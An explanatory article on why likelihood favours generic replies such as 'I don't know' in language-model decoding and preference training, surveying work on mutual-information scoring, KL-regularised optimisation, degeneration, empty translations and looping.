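# Generic responses and the use of likelihood in preference training of language models

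## What is a generic high-prior response, and why might likelihood favour it?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a question, it assigns some probability to every possible answer, and a few answers, such as "I don't know", "it depends" and "that's a great question", get a fairly high probability whatever the question is. These are generic responses. They would fit very many prompts, so they give little information specific to any one of them. The problem predates today's chatbots. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) reported that neural dialogue systems tended to answer "I don't know" regardless of the message, and they suspected that likelihood was the wrong thing to optimise.

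Preference training is a later stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. Several methods for this stage use the model's probabilities to score responses. If the model already assigns higher probabilities to generic responses, the training might strengthen that tendency. Whether it does depends on which probability a method uses and what the method compares it with.

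### Likelihood, length and the response prior

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces a response y to a prompt x one token at a time, and at each step it gives a probability for the next token in light of the prompt and everything written so far. The sequence likelihood is the product of these probabilities:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

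A product of many numbers below one soon becomes tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A response whose log-probability is 1 nat higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Each extra token adds a zero or negative term to a response's log-likelihood, so long responses tend to have low likelihood whatever their merit. Length-normalised likelihood corrects for this by dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), which studies how to pick multiple-choice answers with GPT-2 and GPT-3, describes this as the standard way to score options because it works better than the raw sum. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a preference-training method of the same name, also uses it, because with raw sums training has to inflate the probability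 of long responses whenever the better response is the longer one.

Length is only part of the story. The response prior, written p(y), is how probable a response is before the prompt enters the calculation. In principle it is an average over all prompts, weighted by how often each occurs. "It depends" has a high prior because it is a passable answer to an enormous number of questions. Bayes' rule connects the prior with the likelihood. The probability of seeing a prompt and a response together is p(x) × p(y|x), and it is equally p(y) × p(x|y). Setting the two equal, dividing by p(x) and taking logarithms gives

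log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

The term p(x|y) is the backward probability, meaning the probability that x was the prompt given the response y. A specific response fits only a handful of prompts. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (2018) assumes that an ordinary reply belongs to only K distinct queries in the training conversations, so each of those queries has a backward probability of roughly 1/K. When a reply serves thousands of queries, the backward probability of any single one is close to zero. The last term, log p(x), is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how those responses compare.

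So likelihood ranks responses by the sum of two things, their relevance to the prompt and their general popularity. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, apply the same split to preference training and warn that a fluent but uninformative reply can gain its score from popularity. Moving the prior to the other side leaves relevance alone, and the result is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

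PMI = log p(y|x) − log p(y) = log p(x|y) − log p(x)

PMI is how much the prompt raises the log-probability of the response, in nats. Li and colleagues proposed choosing the response that maximises this quantity, or a weighted form of it, and called this maximum mutual information (MMI).

Holtzman and colleagues describe a second reason why likelihood can mislead. Different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. If a multiple-choice question asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave little for "whirlpool bath", the only sensible option. Scores that ignore this competition favour answers with few paraphrases. The competition probably lowers the score of detailed advice more than that of a stock phrase, because detailed advice can be worded in many ways and a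 stock phrase usually has one form. Dividing by the prior helps here too, since a rare wording has a low prior as well as a low likelihood.

### An invented example: the tenant's deposit

Suppose a tenant asks what to do about a landlord who has not returned the deposit six weeks after the lease ended. One candidate reply is "It depends on your contract and on local law." Another is "Write to your landlord, cite the date you moved out and ask for an itemised list of deductions." If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the first reply has 10 tokens and the second has 20. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

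| | Generic reply | Specific reply | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 20 | |
| Log-likelihood given the question | −12 | −30 | Generic, by 18 nats |
| Length-normalised likelihood | −1.2 | −1.5 | Generic, by 0.3 per token |
| Log of the response prior | −14 | −55 | |
| PMI | 2 | 25 | Specific, by 23 nats |

The generic reply is about 66 million times as likely as the specific one. Length normalisation removes most of that lead but doesn't change the order; the specific reply would have needed a log-likelihood above −24 to overtake. PMI reverses the order, because the question about the deposit hardly changes the probability of the generic reply but raises the log-probability of the specific reply by 25 nats. In the Bayes decomposition, the generic reply leads by 41 nats on popularity and trails by 23 on relevance, for a net lead of 18 nats, which is the factor of 66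 million. Likelihood favours a generic reply whenever its lead in popularity is larger than its deficit in relevance.

The 18-nat lead is between two exact wordings, so it doesn't imply that a model would answer the tenant with "it depends" almost every time. Millions of specific replies might each be improbable but together account for most of the probability, and a model that samples its answers at random would then usually give one of them. The lead matters most when a procedure searches for the single most probable string or, as in some kinds of preference training, scores individual strings against each other.

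PMI does not measure quality either, since a reply that invents a statute about deposits could have a very high PMI. On real data, the best scoring method depends on the task. Holtzman and colleagues had the largest GPT-3 model pick answers in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. It was right 33.2% of the time by likelihood, 43.8% by length-normalised likelihood and 58.0% by a form of PMI. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, the same three methods were right 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5% of the time.

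### Estimating the prior

Nobody can average over all possible prompts, so p(y) is usually approximated by the probability that the model gives the response after an empty or neutral prompt. PMI is defined with an average over the prompts that users actually send, or at least those in some dataset. As Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) explain in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, the empty prompt instead approximates an average over prompts that the model itself would generate. To test how much this matters, they took 9,691 prompt-response pairs, put each response after ten randomly chosen prompts from the same set, and averaged the probabilities. Across 26 models, the resulting average PMI correlated with the empty-prompt version at 0.81, and the model rankings correlated at 0.69. The two methods therefore agree decently about which models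 respond most to their prompts, but this does not establish that the empty-prompt version is accurate for the single responses that a preference loss compares.

There is reason to doubt estimates of a single answer's prior probability. Holtzman and colleagues found that unconditional estimates "vary wildly", since GPT-2 and GPT-3 never learned to estimate the probability of excerpts without any context. They instead measured each answer's probability after a short neutral phrase from the task, such as the word "because" alone when the question ended in "because". *PromptNCE* (2026), a method that obtains PMI by asking a model for probabilities, treats the prior as a property of the dataset that the model cannot access directly, and supplies four example pairs to anchor the estimate. Liao and colleagues compute p(y) over the whole response with no prompt and describe the computation as exact.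 It gives the exact no-prompt probability, but this is not the same as the response's average probability over prompts.

The choice of stand-in partly determines which replies count as generic. After a neutral phrase such as "Advice for tenants:", the specific reply about the deposit might have a log prior of −40 instead of −55. Its PMI would then fall from 25 to 10, because a reply that is very specific relative to all questions is fairly ordinary among tenants' questions.

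### A case where likelihood favours the specific

Likelihood does not always favour generic text. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested the Pythia models, a family of plain language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on statements such as where a given cyclist was born. It compared a specific completion ("Victoria") with generic ones ("his hometown", "a region in his country") by average surprisal, the length-normalised log-likelihood with its sign reversed. The smaller models gave the generic completions higher likelihood, while the larger models favoured the specific ones. The same pattern held even for made-up people, for whom only the generic completion could be correct.

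Srinivas and colleagues suggest that online text is usually specific because its writers want to inform, and that small models store rare names badly. Short completions of encyclopedic sentences differ greatly from advice to a tenant, but the result still means that the tendency towards generic answers depends on the model and on the kind of text it learned from. Film dialogue, for example, contains "I don't know" far more often than encyclopedias do.

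### Preference training in outline

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. A developer takes a model that has learned from a large body of text and then from good example answers. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another model labels one as chosen and the other as rejected. The result is a preference pair. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns such labels into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that

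P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. A reward model is a network trained to output these rewards by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs, where σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference in reward into the probability of being preferred.

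Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn a high reward. With reward as the only goal, a model has no reason to keep more than one answer: as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, even if several responses tie for the highest reward, moving all the probability to one of them is an optimal solution. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The goal becomes to maximise

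average of r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the trained model's own responses, with π for the trained model and π_ref for the reference. The coefficient β sets the price. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, for instance, used 0.05. The best possible solution has a simple form:

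π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The trained model keeps the reference distribution and multiplies each response's share by a factor that grows with its reward. A small β lets differences in reward dominate, and a large one keeps the model close to where it started.

For two responses to one prompt, Z(x) cancels, and the log-probability gap after training equals the gap in the reference model plus the difference in reward divided by β. In the deposit example, suppose the invented likelihoods come from the reference model. If both replies receive the same reward, the generic one stays 18 nats ahead. For the two to be equally likely, the specific reply's reward must be higher by 18β. At β = 0.05 that is 0.9, which under Bradley-Terry corresponds to judges choosing the specific reply 71% of the time; at β = 0.1 it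 is 1.8, or 86%. The generic reply could therefore remain more likely even when a modest majority of judges prefer the specific one. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the example shows how a KL penalty can fully preserve a preference already present in the reference model.

Current practice combines several such stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the open model family Olmo 3. Its main versions are trained first on example answers, then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty.

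### Generic, predictable, cautious, unvaried

Writers on this subject often conflate four different complaints. A response is generic if it would fit very many prompts, predictable or repetitive if each next word is easy to guess, and cautious if it hedges its claims or declines to make any. A model's responses are unvaried if asking the same question again brings much the same answer. "It depends on your contract and on local law" is generic, predictable and cautious, which may be why the four are easy to confuse. But a response can have one of these properties without the others. "Great question, and I'm glad you asked!" is generic but not cautious, and "You may be owed interest, but only if the lease provides for it" is cautious but quite specific.

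Low PMI is one measure of genericness, and a judge's verdict is another. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a language model a conversation and a reply and asks, yes or no, whether the reply is specific to that context. It words the question in several ways because the verdict can change with the phrasing. Srinivas and colleagues used a model to label completions as specific or generic and found that it agreed with human annotators 87.4% of the time.

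The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, the exponential of the negative length-normalised log-likelihood. The deposit replies have perplexities of about 3.3 and 4.5, a small gap for two texts that differ by 23 nats in PMI. *DETAIL Matters* (2025) nevertheless uses perplexity to measure how specific a prompt is, reading low values as "more generic or familiar phrasing". Since nothing precedes the prompt, its perplexity depends only on its length-normalised prior, and perplexity did fall in that work as the prompts became vaguer. But a famous line of verse would also score as generic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends monitoring token entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token, and the share of four-word sequences that occur only once among the responses to a prompt.

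Researchers often measure caution by counting words. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) scored 33,000 answers from generative search systems with LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories, including tentative and certain language. Such word counts detect "may" and "perhaps" but miss answers that avoid commitment in confident words. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish caution from generality. A speaker who does not know a cyclist's birthplace but says he is Australian has made a true, less specific claim without hedging or refusing.

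Measuring variety takes many samples. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and computed two measures. Per-input diversity, which describes p(y|x), is the variety among the 16 responses to one prompt, averaged over the prompts. Across-input diversity, which describes p(y), is the variety in a set containing one response to each prompt. A model that gives every user the same boilerplate should score low on both. Each measure has three versions: one counts distinct word sequences, one compares sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and one looks for contradictions between responses. Karouzos and colleagues add the Vendi score, the effective number of different responses in a set, which is 1 if all are identical.

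A model's responses can lack variety without being generic. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models prompts for which every option should be equally likely, and more than 94% of calls returned the same option. A model could likewise give every tenant who asks about a deposit the same precise and useful paragraph. Its per-input diversity would be close to zero, but its PMI would be high.

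### Where likelihood enters the training

Preference training can use likelihood in several ways, which may not favour generic answers equally. The most direct is a loss that compares the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses. SimPO compares length-normalised likelihoods without a reference model, while DPO measures each likelihood relative to the reference model's. Likelihood can also be the reward itself, so that responses the model already considers probable receive a higher reward. This does not require human preferences.

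Judges can also introduce a less visible preference for likely responses. If people or AI judges prefer familiar wording when two responses are equally good, their labels depend partly on likelihood, even if the loss has no likelihood term, and a reward model trained on those labels will learn the same preference. Finally, the reference model's distribution is a factor in the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, so any extra probability it gives generic answers remains after training unless the reward outweighs it.

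## What did earlier research find about the most probable answers?

The complaint about dull answers goes back to chatbots of the mid-2010s. These used sequence-to-sequence networks, a design from machine translation that reads a message and then produces a reply word by word. In a paper that appeared online in 2015 and at a conference in 2016, Li and colleagues trained such a network on 20 million message-reply pairs from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles. They searched for its most probable replies with beam search, which extends many partial replies in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones (here, 200) at each step.

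For the message "How old are you?", the network's top reply was "I don't know", with a length-normalised log-likelihood of −0.79, followed by "I'm fine" at −1.06. Replies that gave an age scored lower, with "Twenty-five" at −1.64, "Five" at −1.66 and "Eight" at −1.71. When the network was asked for a name, "I don't know" again ranked first, at −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert". These scores are averages per token, so shortness alone does not explain why the dull replies scored higher. Per token, "I don't know" was about 2.3 times as probable as "Twenty-five".

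"I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the sentences in OpenSubtitles, which Li and colleagues considered a high rate for such a diverse collection. A film character can be any of dozens of ages, so each age gets a small share of the probability. Dull replies also became more common as messages became more complicated. The network answered "How are you doing?" sensibly, but replied to "I'm losing my grip" with "I don't know what you are talking about."

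### Two forms of maximum mutual information

Li and colleagues kept the network and changed the rule for choosing a reply. Their rule picks the reply y that maximises

log p(y|x) − λ log p(y)

where λ sets how heavily a reply pays for being probable in general. At λ = 0 the rule is plain likelihood, and at λ = 1 it is PMI. In the invented example of the tenant's deposit, the specific reply overtakes the generic one once λ passes 0.44. Li and colleagues called this form MMI-antiLM, because its second term is a language model with the sign reversed.

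Bayes' rule gives another form. It implies that log p(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(x|y), and putting this into the rule above yields

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y) − λ log p(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so it can be dropped. This leaves MMI-bidi, a weighted sum of how probable the reply is given the message and how probable the message is given the reply. With exact probabilities, the two forms would rank all replies identically. In practice they differ because MMI-bidi needs a separate backward network, trained with messages and replies swapped, and each form requires its own kind of search.

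MMI-antiLM at first produced ungrammatical text. Subtracting the log prior raises the score of improbable replies, whether they are specific or in broken English. The network's estimates were imperfect, and it overestimated p(y|x) for some broken sentences, so subtracting their very low log prior gave them the highest scores. In theory, a λ below 1 should prevent this, because a broken sentence that is equally improbable with and without the message scores (1 − λ) log p(y|x), which is still very low.

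To avoid ungrammatical replies, Li and colleagues subtracted the prior only for the first few words. They gave two reasons. The first words largely determine the rest of the sentence, so a penalty there best steers the reply away from a stock phrase. Ungrammatical stretches also tended to appear later in the sentence, where the message has less influence on the network and the words already written have more. A penalty that faded gradually worked no better than one that stopped abruptly. Li and colleagues also added a bonus for longer replies.

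MMI-bidi can't be used in a word-by-word search because it includes the probability of the message given the reply, which requires a complete reply. Li and colleagues therefore generated a long list of candidates by ordinary likelihood and reranked it with the backward network. The candidates were usually grammatical because they came from the ordinary model, but reranking can only help if the list already contains a specific reply.

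The test used BLEU, which counts how many word sequences a reply shares with replies written by people, and distinct-2, which is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of words. The Twitter model was trained on 23 million conversations. The test messages for the subtitle model came from film scripts, which identify the speakers.

| Rule for choosing the reply | Twitter: BLEU | Twitter: distinct-2 | Films: BLEU | Films: distinct-2 |
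|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam search | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.0136 |
| Likelihood, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.148 | not reported | not reported |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.0303 |

On film dialogue, four stock sentences made up 32% of the replies that the likelihood rule chose. MMI-antiLM did better there than MMI-bidi, probably because MMI-bidi reranks a list of candidates, and these lists contained few interesting replies. The Twitter result is biased in MMI's favour because the people who assembled the test set partly selected for interesting replies, which a dull reply was less likely to match.

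Li and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare systems on 1,000 Twitter messages, with five judges for each pair of replies. MMI-bidi beat the likelihood baseline by an average of 0.11, where zero means no preference (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). The judges were told to prefer the reply that was more specific to the conversation, so the result is good evidence that MMI-bidi's replies were more specific, but weaker evidence that people would enjoy talking to it. An older translation-style system had a more varied vocabulary, with a distinct-2 of 0.351, but lost to MMI-bidi by 0.29, so the judges were clearly not rewarding varied wording.

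All these models learned by maximum likelihood, which raised the probability of the replies in the data. The system used MMI only to choose a reply. Li and colleagues considered training on it directly but found this difficult, and they wanted to adjust λ without training a new network each time. Their gains therefore show that the model's distribution already contained specific replies, slightly less probable than the dull ones, but not what would happen if the model were trained to maximize mutual information.

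### Rival explanations of dullness

Li and colleagues attributed generic replies to the objective. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018) reviewed several other diagnoses. Some researchers thought the networks lacked randomness, so they fed them a random signal along with the message to vary the replies. Jiang and de Rijke objected that this bypasses the fault, since the underlying model stays the same. Others thought the message had too little influence on the reply, so they strengthened the attention mechanism, the part of a network that lets each new word depend on particular words in the message.

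Jiang and de Rijke suggested that models give generic replies because they are over-confident. They trained a small dialogue model and plotted its next-word probabilities while it produced a generic reply. The probability of the most likely next word kept growing as the reply went on, which they called a snowball effect. They proposed penalising very confident predictions during training, but they did not test the idea, and their plots came from a single message.

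*Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2017) tested the hypothesis that dialogue is harder than translation because a message has many equally good replies with different meanings, while a sentence has only a few good translations. The researchers took a working English-to-German system, trained on 5.8 million sentence pairs, and shuffled some of the pairs so that English sentences were paired with unrelated German ones. If the hypothesis was right, the translations should become short and empty, like chatbot replies.

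Shuffling the pairs made the system's translations shorter, although the effect was small until all the pairs were shuffled. The translations were 98.9% as long as human ones without shuffling, 92.6% with three quarters of the pairs shuffled, and 74.0% with all of them shuffled. The dialogue system's replies were 81.3% as long as human ones. As shuffling increased, the translations also used a narrower vocabulary and more common words.

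When the sentence pairs are fully shuffled, the English sentence carries no information about the German one. The best a model can do is learn the prior p(y), so a search for the most probable output returns whatever is most probable in general. Real dialogue lies between this case and ordinary translation. The analogy is imperfect, because a conversational turn can have several right replies, while shuffling pairs sentences with wrong translations. Still, the experiment changed only the data and kept the network and the objective fixed, so it is better evidence about causes than a remedy that happens to work. The result also fits with Li and colleagues' account, since the likelihood objective was the same in both tasks and led to generic outputs only where the input left the output open.

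### An early attempt to train on mutual information

Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, used mutual information in training. They also criticised earlier work for treating informativeness and diversity as one problem. The two are different, since a chatbot that alternates between "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" gives diverse but uninformative answers.

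The AIM method has separate components for making a chatbot's replies diverse and informative. For diversity, a second network learns to distinguish generated replies from human ones, and the chatbot learns to make the two hard to tell apart. For informativeness, the chatbot receives a reward equal to log q(x|y), where q is a backward network that predicts the message x from the reply y. "I don't know" gets a low reward because almost any message could have prompted it.

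The reward has a justification in information theory. The mutual information between messages and replies is the entropy of the messages, which training cannot change, plus the average of log p(x|y). The true p(x|y) is unknown, but replacing it with any other distribution q can only lower that average. The reward is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and raising this bound increases the mutual information or makes q more accurate. A version called DAIM trains the backward network in the same adversarial way, because it can also become bland and predict the same message for every reply.

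On two million Reddit exchanges, distinct-2 rose from 0.153 for a likelihood model to 0.205 for AIM and 0.220 for DAIM, while human replies scored 0.616. Most of the gain came from the adversarial part, which reached 0.199 without a mutual information term. Human judgments were much closer. Across 600 messages with seven judges each, the judges found DAIM's replies more informative than MMI-bidi's in 51.6% of comparisons. AIM's replies beat MMI-bidi's in 50.4%, which was statistically no different from a tie. Human replies beat DAIM's in 61.5% of comparisons.

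The same experiment also partly replicates the work of Li and colleagues, and the results are not very encouraging. On Reddit, MMI-bidi had a lower distinct-2 here than plain likelihood (0.127 against 0.153), and judges found it more informative in only 51.0% of comparisons. The human result was in the same direction as before, but the size of the benefit evidently depends on the model, the data and what the judges are told to look for.

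### Why the most probable text is untypical

Li and colleagues might have avoided many dull replies simply by sampling, which means letting the model draw each word at random according to its probabilities. They mentioned sampling but rejected it, arguing that it is better to find the right objective and optimise it exactly than to add noise to a wrong one. Later work suggested that sampling does much more than add noise.

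The most probable sequence can differ greatly from the sequences a random process usually produces. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of about 8%. The number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

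*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to text, using the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. It argues that human writing belongs to the typical set, information theory's term for sequences that are about as predictable per token as the language usually is. A text that uses the most probable word at every step lies outside that set, just as 100 heads in 100 flips does for the coin.

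In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared several methods of generating text with GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters. They gave the model the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. One method, greedy search, takes the most probable token at each step. They computed the perplexity of the continuations under the same model and counted how many ended in a loop, defined as a phrase repeated at least three times.

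| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Search found text to which the model assigned a far higher probability than to human writing, and much of it repeated a single sentence. One cause was that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of another. Sampling from the full distribution avoided these loops, but the text often drifted into nonsense because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together create a real chance of a bad choice at each step. Nucleus sampling, which the same work introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold p. The text it produced had a perplexity close to that of human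 text.

They conjectured that human text is not more probable because people avoid stating the obvious. A writer who wants to inform regularly uses words that the reader could not have guessed. If so, larger models trained on the same next-word objective would not solve the problem, because human text would still be less predictable than the highest-scoring string.

The loops are predictable, but they don't fit many prompts as generic responses do. For example, given a prompt about stranded whales, beam search repeated a sentence about the number of stranded whales on the West Australian coast. MMI subtracts the prior, which helps against stock phrases but would do little against text this specific to its prompt. It could even favour a continuation that copies the prompt, since copied text is improbable in general but very probable given the prompt.

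### Empty translations

Beam search only approximates the most probable output. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find a translation model's most probable output. Each additional token lowers a translation's probability, so they could abandon any partial translation that was less probable than the best complete one found so far. This made the exact search feasible.

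In a test on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, exact search found that the single most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of them. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. BLEU was 30.3 for beam search with a width of 10 but only 2.1 for exact search. Beam search had missed the most probable translation 57.7% of the time, and those failures kept the system usable. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

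An empty string is the most extreme generic response, since it suits every input equally well or badly. Length normalisation removed the bias towards short output. It raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 on the part of the test set where the slower, normalised search could finish. Ordinary beam search without normalisation still scored slightly higher, at 37.0, and Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that normalisation corrects the length but not the underlying fault in the model.

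Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, questioned whether a bad most probable output has to come from a modelling fault. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a tiny share of the training examples contains one of ten bad strings instead. The good abstracts split nearly all of the probability between them, so each gets less than 10⁻³⁰. Once the share of bad examples exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰, a model that learned the data perfectly would give a bad string the highest probability, even if that string was so rare that it would practically never appear in a sample. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, the bad strings would have to make up more than a third of the examples before one of them became the most probable output.

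If this argument is right, bad optima should be most common where there are many good answers. Yoshida and colleagues tested this with an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. The figure fell to 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA further trained on instructions and answers. The empty responses that remained in these versions were mostly to open-ended requests, and LLaMA's non-empty responses were mostly to factual questions with one answer. Training on complete answers thus removed most of the empty optima but not their cause. For another 46 instructions, Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder meaning "no output".

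They also found that when they fixed the length in advance, up to 12 tokens, the most probable translations were almost always fluent and relevant. High probability seems to be a reasonable guide among comparable candidates once degenerate ones are excluded. But fixing the length or dividing by it does not always exclude them. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a model that very occasionally repeats its input instead of translating it produces a bad output of normal length. When the input is long enough, this output will be more probable than every good translation.

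### The likelihood trap

Those results concern only the most probable outputs. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how quality varies with likelihood over a wider range. They had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 continuations, chosen to cover many levels of likelihood, from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Every continuation had exactly 30 tokens, so length could not explain differences between them.

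Text quality rose with likelihood up to a log-likelihood of −58.09, or roughly −1.9 per token, then fell. This fall in quality at high likelihoods has been called the likelihood trap. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, a sensible continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, while one at −14 repeated the prompt. At the lowest likelihoods, the text was gibberish.

Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the turning point. A person who samples from the model will hardly ever see text from that region, but a procedure that keeps pushing likelihood upwards will eventually reach it. For the great majority of text that the model produces, higher likelihood went with higher quality, so likelihood is not a bad signal as such. The turning point applies only to one model, one length and one kind of text, and there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

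A more recent test suggests a similar pattern for correctness. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) used log-probability thresholds to classify answers to mathematical and common-sense questions as right or wrong. Raising the threshold to about −2.5 improved the classification, raising it further to −1.0 made little difference, and raising it above −1.0 made the classification worse. The paper recommends using probability to discard very unlikely answers, not as a quantity to maximise.

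### Competing wordings

Multiple-choice tests avoid the search problem, since a model only has to score a few given options. Likelihood can mislead there as well. To correct for competition between wordings, which they call surface form competition, Holtzman and colleagues scored answers by a form of PMI that takes its prior from a neutral phrase:

domain-conditional PMI = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | neutral phrase)

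They compared this score with likelihood, length-normalised likelihood and other baselines on 16 test sets, using eight models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Domain-conditional PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, switching from likelihood to this score raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 85.2% to 89.2% on COPA, a test of cause and effect. Likelihood was better on an easy science exam, 73.5% to 63.3%, apparently because many of the correct answers were stock phrases, and subtracting the prior discards useful information when the right answer is the conventional one.

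To check the explanation, they reversed the COPA questions, measuring how probable the effect is given each cause rather than how probable each cause is given the effect. Every option is then scored on the same string, so the score no longer depends on how probable the option's own wording is. For example, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30 AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 as reasons for a bar to close. After the reversal, the log-probability of the bar closing was about −12 given either reason.

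They took the overall result as evidence that competition between wordings is the main reason likelihood falls behind. That explanation is plausible but not established. If it were right, plain likelihood should improve once the reversal removes the competition, but it improved for four of the eight models, stayed level for one and got worse for three, including the largest. However, reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

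Holtzman and colleagues also made two suggestions that bear on open conversation. They noted that "I don't know" often gets high probability as an answer, and hypothesised that competition between wordings may cause generic output when a model is very uncertain. They did not test this. They also suggested why length normalisation works as well as it does. Tokenisers tend to split text so that most tokens are about equally common, so the number of tokens is a crude estimate of how improbable a string is in general. Dividing by length would therefore correct for part of the prior, though much less precisely than PMI does.

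### Tests on newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models that are tiny by 2026 standards, and better training has made some of the failures rarer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions, but found it again in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They tested the models on problems from AIME, a school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

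Under greedy search, the 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its responses. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. Among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the smallest Qwen version looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3 looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Sampling with more randomness largely removed the loops, but the smaller models still wrote longer solutions than their teacher, which suggests that the randomness did not fix the underlying cause.

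Pipis and colleagues explain part of this with simple arithmetic. Suppose the training data contain the right next step 70% of the time and a restatement of a known fact 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the right step from three other plausible ones, maximum-likelihood training makes it divide the 70% among all four, at 17.5% each. Restating the fact keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable action. In general, an easy option with probability p keeps it, while n hard options that the model can't tell apart get (1 − p)/n each. The same arithmetic could apply equally well to "I don't know", because a stock reply is an easy option and a person's age is a hard one. A safe reply should then rank first when the model is uncertain and lose that place as the model learns more. This agrees with the findings that larger models loop less and that looping is less common on easier problems.

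Repetition also appears when models have no particular task. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8% of generations, often with long repeated phrases. The rate was 10.3% for Qwen models and 1.9% for DeepSeek models, so it depends on how a developer trained the model.

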